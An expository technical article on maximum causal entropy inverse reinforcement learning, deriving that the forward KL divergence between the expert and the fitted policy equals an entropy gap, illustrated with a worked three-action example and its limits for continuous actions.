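# Causal entropy as a bound on the divergence between a learner and an expert in maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning

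## Policies, occupancy measures, entropies and divergences

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns a skill from records of an agent that already has it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, call that agent the expert, whether it is a person, an algorithm or several agents together. They define the task as approximating the expert's policy, or rule for choosing actions. The records may be demonstrations, which list states and the actions the expert took in them, or observations, which list only the states, as a video does, so that the learner has to infer the actions.

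The simplest method is behavioural cloning, which treats demonstrations as a supervised learning problem with states as inputs and actions as labels. It needs no access to the environment, but Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* that its errors compound, because a small mistake leads the learner to a state that the demonstrations barely cover, where it is likely to make a bigger one. Inverse reinforcement learning first looks for a reward function, a score for each state and action, that would account for the expert's behaviour, and then derives a policy from it. Many rewards account for the same behaviour. Some differ in harmless ways, but Gleave and Toyer (2022) note in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that other differences change the optimal policy, perhaps only in states that never occur in the demonstrations.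 *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) applies the same methods to language models, with behavioural cloning as the basic method and matching whole distributions as the more advanced one.

Maximum causal entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) introduced in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, uses a rule from statistics to choose a policy. Among all policies that agree with the data in certain specified respects, it takes the most random one, as measured by entropy. Two theorems bear on whether high entropy is a sign that the learner is close to the expert, because both relate an entropy to a divergence between the two. The first is an exact identity for policies fitted in this way. The second, which Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) proved in *Imitation Learning from Observations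 by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, is an upper bound in which an entropy appears with a minus sign. The theorems use different entropies and different divergences, so each needs a careful definition.

### Trajectories and occupancy measures

The expert and the learner act in the same Markov decision process, which has a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $p_0(s)$ over starting states, and dynamics $p(s' \mid s,a)$, the probability of moving to state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" means that the distribution of the next state depends only on the current state and action. A Markov decision process normally also includes a reward function, but in imitation the learner either infers it or does without it. A policy gives a probability to each action in each state. The expert's policy is $E(a \mid s)$ and the learner's is $\pi(a \mid s)$.

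Running the learner for $T$ steps produces a trajectory $\tau = (s_0, a_0, s_1, \dots, a_{T-1}, s_T)$ with probability

$$P_\pi(\tau) = p_0(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1} \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\, p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t).$$

In the trajectory distribution $P_\pi(\tau)$, only the factors $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$ depend on the learner, so the starting distribution and the dynamics cancel in the ratio $P_E(\tau)/P_\pi(\tau)$.

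In a simple example, a process has one decision and three actions. Actions $a_1$ and $a_2$ both lead to an end state G, and $a_3$ leads to an end state B. The expert chooses the three actions with probabilities (0.72, 0.08, 0.20), so it reaches G 80% of the time. Someone who saw only the end state could not tell $a_1$ from $a_2$. Because there is only one decision and each action has a fixed consequence, the action determines the trajectory, and the trajectory distribution is the same as the action distribution.

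In longer processes it often matters less in what order things happen than where a policy spends its time. The occupancy measure $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ is the share of time that $\pi$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. Over a finite horizon it is a plain average over steps. With an endless horizon it is a weighted one, in which a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 makes later steps count for less. If $d_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the learner is in $s$ and takes $a$ at step $t$, the two versions are

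$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} d_t(s,a) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \rho_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{t \ge 0} (1-\gamma)\,\gamma^t\, d_t(s,a).$$

Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026) use the discounted form in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* and describe it as the policy's statistical "footprint". The factors $1/T$ and $1-\gamma$ make the shares sum to one, but not everyone includes them. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate occupancy for every time step and add up the results. Ho and Ermon, like Yang and colleagues, drop the $1-\gamma$, so their occupancies sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at the $\gamma = 0.99$ that Yang and colleagues use in their experiments.

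This convention is mostly harmless. The divergence between two such unnormalised measures is 100 times the divergence between the normalised ones, and the entropy is 100 times the normalised entropy, minus a constant of about 461 (100 log 100). The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, and neither does the factor of 100 as long as every term of the objective carries it. But adding an entropy summed over discounted time to a divergence measured per step multiplies the entropy weight by 100, which is easy to miss.

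Summing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ over actions gives the state occupancy $\rho_\pi(s)$. If the policy is stationary, meaning that it does not change with time, dividing $\rho_\pi(s,a)$ by $\rho_\pi(s)$ recovers it: $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho_\pi(s,a)/\rho_\pi(s)$ wherever $\rho_\pi(s) > 0$. Ho and Ermon use this correspondence to switch between policies and occupancies, depending on which is easier to optimise. The expert's occupancy does not determine what the expert would do in states it never reaches, so a learner that matches the occupancy perfectly has learned nothing about how to act there.

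Nor is every distribution over state-action pairs the occupancy of some policy. Time spent in a state has to come from the start or from a transition, and Zhu and colleagues write this as a balance equation:

$$\rho_\pi(s') = \underbrace{\gamma \sum_{s,a} p(s' \mid s,a)\,\rho_\pi(s,a)}_{\text{arrivals from other steps}} + \underbrace{(1-\gamma)\,p_0(s')}_{\text{starts}}.$$

A learner can pick its actions freely, but it controls its states only through them.

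### Causal entropy, state entropy and occupancy entropy

The Shannon entropy of a distribution $q$ is $H(q) = -\sum_x q(x)\log q(x)$. It is the average of $-\log q(x)$, the surprise of outcome $x$, which is larger for less likely outcomes. With natural logarithms, entropy is measured in nats. A distribution over $n$ outcomes has zero entropy when one outcome is certain and maximum entropy, $\log n$, when all are equally likely.

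Causal entropy is the average surprise of an agent's actions, given what the agent knows when it acts:

$$H(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} -\log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_\pi$ is the average over the learner's own trajectories, and where each term gets a weight $\gamma^t$ in the discounted case. Dividing by $T$, or multiplying by $1-\gamma$, turns the total into a per-step figure, $H(a \mid s)$. (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, print the definition without its minus sign. It must be a slip, because they explain the quantity as the amount of options the policy has in each state.) For the expert of the example the three terms are 0.2365, 0.2021 and 0.3219, and the causal entropy is 0.760 nats. Rounding each term to three places before adding gives 0.761, which is slightly too high. The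 ceiling is log 3 = 1.099, which only the uniform policy reaches.

The word "causal" means that the formula does not condition on states that come after the action. Ziebart and colleagues point out that ordinary conditional entropy would condition on all the states, including later ones that partly reveal the action. In the example, an onlooker who learns that the outcome was B knows that the action was $a_3$. One who learns that it was G assigns probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 to $a_1$ and $a_2$, which gives an entropy of 0.325 nats. The ordinary conditional entropy is therefore 0.8 × 0.325 = 0.260 nats, compared with a causal entropy of 0.760. The difference of 0.500 is exactly the entropy of the outcome. An agent does not know the outcome when it chooses its action, so 0.760 is the right measure of how random its choice is.

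Gleave and Toyer show that the entropy of whole trajectories is the causal entropy plus the entropy of the environment's transitions, and that maximising it therefore creates a bias towards actions with uncertain results. Suppose $a_3$ led to G or B on the toss of a coin. Without constraints from data, the policy of highest causal entropy would still choose each action a third of the time, but the policy of highest trajectory entropy would choose $a_3$ half the time because the coin toss adds entropy. In deterministic environments the transitions have zero entropy, so the two entropies are equal.

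The occupancy measure has an entropy of its own, $H(s,a) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\rho_\pi(s,a)$, and so does the state occupancy, $H(s) = -\sum_s \rho_\pi(s)\log\rho_\pi(s)$. The three entropies fit together. Because $\rho_\pi(s,a) = \rho_\pi(s)\,\pi(a \mid s)$, the logarithm splits in two:

$$H(s,a) = -\sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\pi(a \mid s)\; -\; \sum_{s,a}\rho_\pi(s,a)\log\rho_\pi(s).$$

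The first sum is the per-step causal entropy. In the second, $\log\rho_\pi(s)$ does not involve the action, so summing over actions leaves $-\sum_s\rho_\pi(s)\log\rho_\pi(s)$, the state entropy. Hence

$$H(s,a) = H(a \mid s) + H(s),$$

which is the ordinary chain rule of entropy, as in MIT's *Convexity and related notions*, with states and actions as the two variables. A quick check: let a policy spend half its time in each of two states, tossing a fair coin between two actions in one and always doing the same thing in the other. The causal entropy is half of log 2, or 0.347, the state entropy is log 2, or 0.693, and the entropy of the occupancy shares (1/4, 1/4, 1/2) is indeed 1.040.

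The derivation assumes a stationary policy. Over a finite horizon, the best policy often depends on the time step, and the conditional distribution computed from the averaged occupancy then mixes the policies used at different steps. For example, an agent that always goes left on even steps and right on odd steps has a causal entropy of zero, but the averaged occupancy gives each action a probability of one half and therefore an entropy of log 2. The identity holds again if the state includes the time step.

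Papers use the name "causal entropy" for two of these quantities. Ziebart and colleagues and Ho and Ermon use it for the entropy of actions given the state, $H(a \mid s)$. Yang and colleagues use it in their main theorem for the entropy of the whole state-action occupancy, $H(s,a)$, and in their appendix for $H(a \mid s)$. Here causal entropy always means $H(a \mid s)$, and $H(s,a)$ is called occupancy entropy. The difference between the two can be arbitrarily large. An agent that walks once round a ring of ten states, always stepping clockwise, has a causal entropy of zero and an occupancy entropy of log 10 = 2.303. Someone who read the theorem with the usual meaning and added a standard bonus for random actions would be optimizing only one of the two terms in the bound. The three-action example does not distinguish the two entropies, because its only decision comes in its only starting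 state, so the state entropy is zero and both equal 0.760.

When actions are continuous, such as the torque on a robot's joint, sums become integrals, the upper bound $\log n$ no longer applies, and entropy can be negative. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour define entropy relative to a fixed reference measure on the actions. Under this definition, a policy that always picks one exact torque has an entropy of minus infinity.

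### Divergences and Jensen's inequality

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between distributions $p$ and $q$ is

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}.$$

*Two tales for a geometric Jensen–Shannon divergence* (2025) explains the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ as the average extra surprise of someone who expects $q$ when the outcomes come from $p$. It is zero when the distributions agree, and it is not symmetric. Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi)$, is large when the learner $\pi$ gives low probability to something the expert $E$ does. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,E)$, is large when the learner does something the expert rarely does. Either is infinite if its first distribution allows an outcome that its second rules out.

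That a KL divergence is never negative follows from Jensen's inequality, which also turns up, sometimes unnecessarily, in arguments about entropy bounds. For a convex function $f$, one whose graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points, and a random quantity $X$,

$$f(\mathbb{E}[X]) \le \mathbb{E}[f(X)].$$

For a concave function the inequality reverses. Equality holds if $X$ never varies. For example, suppose $X$ is 0.2 or 0.8 with equal probability and $f(x) = -\log x$, which is convex. The mean of $X$ is 0.5, and $f(0.5) = 0.693$. This is less than the mean of $f(X)$, which is 0.916, the average of 1.609 and 0.223. The divergence $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$ is the average of $-\log(q/p)$ under $p$. By Jensen's inequality, it is at least $-\log$ of the average of $q/p$. That average is the total probability $q$ gives to outcomes with positive probability under $p$, which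 is at most one, so the divergence is at least zero.

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares both distributions with their equal mixture $m = \tfrac12(p+q)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m) = H(m) - \tfrac12 H(p) - \tfrac12 H(q).$$

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is symmetric and never exceeds log 2 ≈ 0.693. *On a generalization of the Jensen-Shannon divergence and the JS-symmetrization of distances* (Nielsen, 2019) proves this upper bound in one line by noting that $m$ is everywhere at least half of $p$, so the ratio $p/m$ is at most 2. Jensen's inequality is needed only for the lower bound of zero, which follows from the concavity of entropy.

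All three divergences can compare trajectory distributions or occupancy measures, and the choice makes a difference. For trajectories the cancellation noted earlier gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_\pi) = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\log\frac{E(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}\Big],$$

with no dynamics in it except through the states that the expert visits. Behavioural cloning minimises the average of $-\log\pi(a \mid s)$ over the expert's data, and so, up to a constant that depends only on the expert, it minimises this forward KL. The trajectory version is the stricter of the two, because an occupancy measure is a summary of a trajectory distribution and summarising can only reduce a KL divergence.

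Other methods minimise other divergences, mostly between occupancies. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning trains a classifier to tell the learner's behaviour from the expert's and turns the classifier's output into a reward. According to Ghasemipour and colleagues, this minimises reverse KL. The generative adversarial method of Ho and Ermon minimises Jensen–Shannon divergence minus a weighted causal entropy. People often call a divergence mode-covering if it makes the learner spread over everything the expert does, as forward KL does, and mode-seeking if it lets the learner settle on one of the expert's behaviours, as reverse KL does. Ghasemipour and colleagues group Jensen–Shannon with reverse KL as more mode-seeking, while *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019) classifies it as mode-covering.

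### Equal entropy, opposite preferences

Five possible learners in the three-action example show how little entropy alone reveals about any of these divergences.

| Learner's policy ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$) | Chance of G | Causal entropy | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of the expert (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.760 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ exchanged (0.08, 0.72, 0.20) | 0.80 | 0.760 | 1.406 | 1.406 | 0.294 |
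| $a_1$ and $a_3$ exchanged (0.20, 0.08, 0.72) | 0.28 | 0.760 | 0.666 | 0.666 | 0.156 |
| Uniform (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 0.67 | 1.099 | 0.338 | 0.389 | 0.086 |
| Always $a_1$ (1, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 0 | infinite | 0.329 | 0.108 |

The first three policies have the same entropy, because entropy depends only on the list of probabilities, not on which action each one belongs to. One of the three is a perfect copy of the expert, and another strongly prefers the action that the expert almost never takes. An upper bound on the KL divergence that used only the learner's entropy would be the same for all three, so it could be no lower than 1.406 for the copy, whose true divergence is zero.

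In a way, the last two rows count more against the idea that randomness brings a learner closer to the expert. The uniform policy has the most entropy possible and the policy that always plays $a_1$ has none, yet the second is slightly closer to the expert in reverse KL. The uniform policy is closer in forward KL, which is infinite for the other policy because the expert sometimes takes actions that policy never takes. The uniform policy is also closer in Jensen–Shannon divergence, but only slightly.

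Entropy measures how close a distribution is to uniform. Lecture notes on information theory by Xie give the identity $\log n - H(p) = \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\text{uniform})$ for $n$ outcomes. For the expert this is 1.099 − 0.760 = 0.338 (computed before rounding), which equals the uniform learner's forward KL. Raising a learner's entropy without other constraints moves it towards the uniform policy, which imitates the expert well only if the expert's own policy is nearly uniform.

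Any useful bound therefore also needs a term or condition that depends on the particular expert. For a fitted maximum causal entropy policy, this is feature matching, which requires the learner's expected totals of certain measured quantities to equal the expert's. In a reverse KL objective, it is the expert's log-density, which penalises the learner for actions that the expert avoids. If a theorem bounds divergence using negative entropy and the expert enters the bound only through a constant, the entropy term cannot pull the learner towards the expert.

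## Fitting a maximum causal entropy policy and computing its divergence from the expert

Feature matching starts from a list of quantities that somebody thinks worth copying, such as the number of left turns on a drive or how long a robot stays upright. Let $f(s,a)$ be the vector of these features for a single step, and let

$$F(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} f(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

be the learner's expected totals. Feature matching requires $F(\pi) = F(E)$. These totals matter because, if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of the features, two policies with equal totals earn the same expected reward, whatever the weights are.

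Many policies usually meet the requirement. If "reaches G" is the only feature in the three-action example, every policy that gives $a_1$ and $a_2$ a combined probability of 0.8 qualifies. One is the expert's own policy, and another swaps the probabilities of $a_1$ and $a_2$ and has a forward KL of 1.406. No deterministic policy qualifies, because it would reach G either always or never. When the expert is imperfect, often only a stochastic policy can match the features.

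### The constrained problem and the fitting procedure

Among the policies that match, Ziebart and colleagues choose the one that solves

$$\max_\pi \; H(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad F(\pi) = F(E),$$

where the dynamics are known and the policy $\pi_t(a \mid s)$ may depend on the time step. They attach a multiplier to each feature, collect the multipliers in a vector $\theta$, and form the Lagrangian

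$$\Lambda(\pi,\theta) = H(\pi) + \theta\cdot\big(F(\pi) - F(E)\big).$$

For a fixed $\theta$, the term $\theta\cdot F(E)$ is constant, so maximising the Lagrangian over policies means maximising the causal entropy plus the expected total of $r(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a)$. The original problem had no reward, but $r$, which comes from the multipliers, acts as one here. The maximising policy is therefore the soft-optimal policy for $r$ with an entropy weight of 1.

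The soft Bellman recursion computes this policy backwards from the last step. It sets $V_T = 0$ and then, for each earlier step,

$$Q_t(s,a) = \theta\cdot f(s,a) + \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),$$

$$V_t(s) = \log\sum_a \exp Q_t(s,a), \qquad \pi_t(a \mid s) = \exp\big(Q_t(s,a) - V_t(s)\big).$$

$Q_t$ is the reward of an action plus the average value of the next state, and $V_t$ is the value of a state. The recursion is the same as ordinary value iteration, the standard way to find an optimal policy, except that it replaces the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials.

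That logarithm comes from choosing the action probabilities $q(a)$ in a single state to maximise expected value plus entropy, $\sum_a q(a)\,[Q(a) - \log q(a)]$. The formula for the policy gives $Q(a) = V + \log\pi(a)$, and substituting this turns the sum into $V - \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,\pi)$. The best choice is therefore $q = \pi$, and the maximum is $V$.

The value of a state thus includes the entropy that the agent can still collect from there. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) gives an example with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first turn. The choice between two routes after the shared turn adds log 2 to the value of that turn, so the recursion gives the turn probability 2/3 and each of the three routes probability 1/3. A rule that compared only the best reward available after each turn would give the separate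 route probability 1/2 and the other two 1/4 each.

It remains to find $\theta$. The maximum of the Lagrangian over policies is the dual function

$$g(\theta) = \bar V_0 - \theta\cdot F(E),$$

where $\bar V_0$ is the average of $V_0(s_0)$ over starting states. Solving the original problem amounts to minimising $g$. Its gradient is $F(\pi_\theta) - F(E)$, so each step moves $\theta$ in the direction of expert features minus learner features. If the learner reaches G too rarely, the weight on G goes up. The whole procedure is as follows.

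1. Compute $F(E)$ from the demonstrations and start from any $\theta$, for example zero.
2. Run the recursion from the last step to the first to get $\pi_\theta$.
3. Start from $p_0$, push the distribution over states forward through $\pi_\theta$ and the dynamics, and add up the expected features to get $F(\pi_\theta)$.
4. Replace $\theta$ with $\theta + \alpha\,(F(E) - F(\pi_\theta))$, where $\alpha$ is a small step size. Go back to step 2 until the difference is negligible.

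(Anyone who implements step 3 from the 2010 paper should know that its printed algorithm has the probability of an action where it needs the probability of the next state.)

In the example, $\theta$ is a single number. At $\theta = 0$ the policy is uniform and reaches G with probability 0.667, which is 0.133 too low. With $\alpha = 1$, the weight goes to 0.133 and then to 0.238. It settles where

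$$\frac{2e^\theta}{2e^\theta + 1} = 0.8,$$

that is, at $\theta = \log 2 = 0.693$. The fitted policy is (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

The dual function is convex, so gradient steps of a suitable size cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Whether the original problem is convex depends on the choice of variables, so Ziebart and colleagues can be right to treat it as convex, and Gleave and Toyer can be right that in general it is not. The probability of being in some state at step 5 contains a product of the probabilities of earlier actions, so feature totals are not linear in the individual probabilities $\pi_t(a \mid s)$. But feature totals are linear in those products, which are the variables Ziebart and colleagues use, and in the occupancy measure of each time step, in which causal entropy is concave. Alkır, Saldı and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field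 Games with Average Reward*, use occupancy measures to get a convex problem for large populations of interacting agents.

Ziebart and colleagues also require that some policy match the features while giving every action a positive probability. This fails if the expert always reaches G. The matching policy with the highest entropy would then be (0.5, 0.5, 0), but no finite $\theta$ gives $a_3$ a probability of exactly zero, so the procedure would increase $\theta$ forever. Requiring the features to match only within a small tolerance solves this.

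### Why the entropy must be causal

Suppose an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 0 and a risky one with a reward of +2 or −2, each equally likely. In the soft Bellman recursion, the value of the risky action is its average reward, ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2) = 0. Both actions have the same value, so the policy takes each with probability 0.5.

The 2008 model works with whole trajectories instead. It weights each one by the exponential of its total reward, multiplied by the probabilities of its transitions, and the weight of an action is the sum over the trajectories that begin with it. For the safe action this is $e^0 = 1$. For the risky one it is

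$$\tfrac12 e^{2} + \tfrac12 e^{-2} = 3.762,$$

so the model takes the risky action with probability 3.762/4.762 = 0.79. The model averages the exponentials of the payoffs, whereas the causal model takes the exponential of the average, and the good outcome dominates an average of exponentials.

This preference for risk differs from the one that comes from maximising the entropy of whole trajectories, which favours a coin toss even when nothing depends on it. If both payoffs of the risky action were zero, its weight would be ½ + ½ = 1 and the 2008 model would be indifferent too. The model is distorted because it treats luck as something the agent can partly choose. It gives the winning trajectory a probability of 0.776, although no policy can win more than half the time. Gleave and Toyer call the penalty for relying on a favourable outcome a "log cost". A transition of probability one half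 reduces a trajectory's log weight by only log 2 = 0.693, which any larger reward outweighs. If the risky action's payoffs were +10 and −100, averaging −45, the 2008 model would still take it with probability above 0.9999, while the causal model would take it with probability of about $3 \times 10^{-20}$.

In deterministic environments each action has one outcome, so the two averages are the same and the models agree. For random environments, the 2008 paper presents its formula as an approximation that assumes random transitions have a limited effect on behaviour. This assumption held in the paper's main experiment, which modelled the routes of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, because a driver who turns into a road ends up on that road. On routes held back from training, the average log-probability was −6.85 under the trajectory model and −7.91 under a model that compared only the best route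 after each turn.

Another advantage of the causal model is that a policy can produce its trajectory distribution even when the environment is random. The trajectory KL therefore compares two distributions that can both occur, and the derivations below rely on this.

### Regularised regret equals the entropy weight times the divergence

Let the learner have the soft-optimal policy $\pi^*$ for some reward $r$ and entropy weight $\lambda$, and let

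$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t)\Big] + \lambda H(\pi)$$

be the quantity that this policy maximises. The expert's regularised regret is $J(\pi^*) - J(E)$, the amount by which the expert falls short of the maximum. It is proportional to the forward KL between the two trajectory distributions:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(E) = \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*)$ is short for $\mathrm{KL}(P_E\,\|\,P_{\pi^*})$. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove this for continuous as well as finite spaces, using a sum in which nearly all terms cancel. With a general entropy weight, the recursion has $V_t = \lambda\log\sum_a\exp(Q_t/\lambda)$ and $\pi^*_t = \exp((Q_t - V_t)/\lambda)$. The proof then takes four steps.

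1. Take the logarithm of the policy and substitute the definition of $Q_t$:

$$\lambda\log\pi^*_t(a \mid s) = r(s,a) + \sum_{s'}p(s' \mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s') - V_t(s).$$

2. Average this along the expert's trajectories and add up the steps. The expert's next state follows $p(s' \mid s,a)$, so the middle term at step $t$ has the same average as $V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})$, which the last term subtracts again at step $t+1$. Only the very first value survives:

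$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t\log\pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)\Big] = \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \bar V_0.$$

3. Do the same along the learner's own trajectories. The left-hand side is now $-\lambda H(\pi^*)$, so $\bar V_0 = J(\pi^*)$.

4. Write the trajectory KL as $-H(E) - \mathbb{E}_E[\sum_t\log\pi^*_t(a_t \mid s_t)]$, multiply by $\lambda$, and insert the two results:

$$\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*) = J(\pi^*) - \mathbb{E}_E\Big[\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)\Big] - \lambda H(E) = J(\pi^*) - J(E).$$

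The argument works for any policy in place of the expert's. Since a KL divergence is never negative, it follows that $\pi^*$ is optimal and that every optimal policy has the same trajectory distribution.

In the example, the reward is log 2 for reaching G and the entropy weight is 1. The maximum is $J(\pi^*)$ = log(2 + 2 + 1) = 1.609. The expert gets 0.8 × 0.693 + 0.760 = 1.315. The difference is 0.294, and computing the divergence directly gives the same number:

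$$0.72\log\frac{0.72}{0.4} + 0.08\log\frac{0.08}{0.4} + 0.20\log\frac{0.20}{0.20} = 0.423 - 0.129 + 0 = 0.294.$$

A small regret can correspond to a large divergence when the entropy weight $\lambda$ is small. With $\lambda = 0.01$, a regret of 0.01 means a divergence of 1 nat, more than three times the divergence in the example.

The identity also explains what the fitting procedure does before it has finished. With $\lambda = 1$ and $r = \theta\cdot f$, it becomes

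$$\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = g(\theta) - H(E).$$

The expert's entropy doesn't depend on $\theta$, so minimising the dual function $g$ is the same as minimising the forward KL over the soft-optimal policies that the features allow. Gleave and Toyer reach the same conclusion by showing that a gradient step on $g$ is a step towards maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. Behavioural cloning also minimises this divergence, but over a policy class chosen by the designer. $H(E)$ is usually unknown, so the divergence is too, but any decrease in $g$ lowers the divergence by the same amount. In the example, fitting lowers $g$ from 1.099 to 1.055 and the divergence from 0.338 to 0.294.

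### With matched features, the divergence is an entropy gap

For a reward $\theta\cdot f$ and an entropy weight of 1, writing out both sides of the regret gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi_\theta) = H(\pi_\theta) - H(E) + \theta\cdot\big(F(\pi_\theta) - F(E)\big).$$

When the features match, the last term is zero. The fitted policy $\pi^*$ therefore satisfies

$$\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*) = H(\pi^*) - H(E).$$

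This is an equality, and deriving it does not require Jensen's inequality or any other. In the example, the fitted policy has an entropy of 1.0549 nats and the expert has 0.7605, so the divergence is the difference, 0.294 nats. All of the divergence comes from the choice between $a_1$ and $a_2$ at G. The fitted policy splits its visits to G evenly between the two actions, which gives an entropy of 0.693 nats, while the expert splits them nine to one, which gives 0.325. Multiplying the difference between these entropies by the 0.8 probability of reaching G also gives 0.294.

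If the actions are discrete, the expert's entropy cannot be negative, and it follows that

$$\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*) \le H(\pi^*).$$

The causal entropy $H(\pi^*)$ therefore bounds the divergence between learner and expert. The bound is useful because it can be computed from the fitted policy alone. It is loose by exactly $H(E)$, so it is tight for a deterministic expert and poor for a very random one. In the example, the bound is 1.055 and the divergence is 0.294. High entropy in the fitted policy means that the features have left much of the expert's behaviour undetermined, which runs against the intuition that more randomness is safer.

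The equality and the bound rest on several conditions:

- The feature totals are the expert's exact expectations. Averages from a finite set of demonstrations differ from these, which leaves an error in the equation.
- The learner knows the dynamics, and the expert acts under the same ones. Otherwise the values in step 2 of the proof do not cancel.
- The fitting procedure has converged. A learner that has not yet matched the features still has the last term in its divergence.
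- The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Gleave and Toyer note that people also fit non-linear rewards, such as neural networks, by maximum likelihood. The regret identity still holds for these, but the entropy gap equals the divergence only if learner and expert earn the same expected reward.

The condition on convergence is easy to break. After two steps of the procedure, when $\theta$ is 0.238, the entropy gap is 0.332, which slightly overestimates the true divergence of 0.313. If a poorly chosen step size took $\theta$ to 5, the policy would reach G 99.7% of the time and have an entropy of 0.713. Its divergence from the expert would be 0.936, so the entropy would no longer bound it.

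If discounting gives each step a weight of $\gamma^t$, the same cancellation works, but the left-hand side becomes a discounted sum of the KL divergences between the two action distributions in the states that the expert visits. This sum is no longer the KL divergence between trajectory distributions, because later steps count for less. Gleave and Toyer similarly point out that the likelihood is no longer a normalised probability once it includes discount factors.

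These results do not carry over to reverse KL. For the fitted policy in the example, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,E)$ is 0.409, which is not the entropy gap. An expert that played (0.8, 0, 0.2) would produce the same fitted policy, because it would reach G as often as the original expert. The forward KL would be 0.555, still below the bound of 1.055, but the reverse KL would be infinite because this expert never plays $a_2$.

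### Why the bound fails for continuous actions

The equality $\mathrm{KL}(E\,\|\,\pi^*) = H(\pi^*) - H(E)$ also holds for continuous actions, provided both entropies are finite. But the last step, which drops $H(E)$, is not valid in general for continuous actions because their entropy can be negative.

Suppose the action is a number between 0 and 1 and there are no features to match. The fitted policy is then uniform and has entropy log 1 = 0. If the expert chooses uniformly within an interval of width 0.01, its entropy is log 0.01 ≈ −4.605. The divergence is therefore about 4.605, which exceeds the supposed bound of zero.

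For a continuous action, the bound depends on the units. If the same action ran from 0 to 100, the fitted policy's entropy would be log 100 = 4.605 and the expert's would be zero, so the bound would hold with equality. The two policies and their divergence would be the same as before. Changing units shifts both entropies by the same amount, so only their difference stays fixed. If the expert always picks one exact value, its divergence from any fitted policy with a density is infinite. Robot actions are usually continuous, so an engineer cannot tell from $H(\pi^*)$ alone how far a robot is from its demonstrator.

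### Better features lower the entropy and the divergence

The expert's entropy is fixed, so the only way to shrink the gap is to choose features that lower the fitted policy's entropy. Fitting the example with four sets of features gives the following results.

| Features | Fitted policy ($a_1$, $a_2$, $a_3$) | Causal entropy | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) | 1.099 | 0.338 |
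| Reaches G | (0.40, 0.40, 0.20) | 1.055 | 0.294 |
| Uses $a_1$ | (0.72, 0.14, 0.14) | 0.787 | 0.027 |
| Reaches G and uses $a_1$ | (0.72, 0.08, 0.20) | 0.760 | 0 |

With both features, the fitted policy is the expert's own. Two totals are enough to determine three probabilities that sum to one.

Adding a feature cannot raise the divergence. It can only remove candidate policies, which cannot increase the highest entropy among them. The new fitted policy still matches the old features, so it can take the expert's place in the entropy-gap identity. This means the fall in entropy, and so in divergence, equals the KL from the new fitted policy to the old one. A feature that depends entirely on the others brings no improvement. For example, "reaches B" is redundant once "reaches G" is included, because their totals always sum to one.

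"Reaches G" alone lowers the divergence by only 0.044, because the uniform policy already reaches G two thirds of the time. "Uses $a_1$" alone lowers it by 0.311. However, a learner fitted with only "uses $a_1$" reaches G 86% of the time, compared with the expert's 80%, so someone who cares only about matching the expert's rate of reaching G might prefer "reaches G", even though it leaves a larger divergence.

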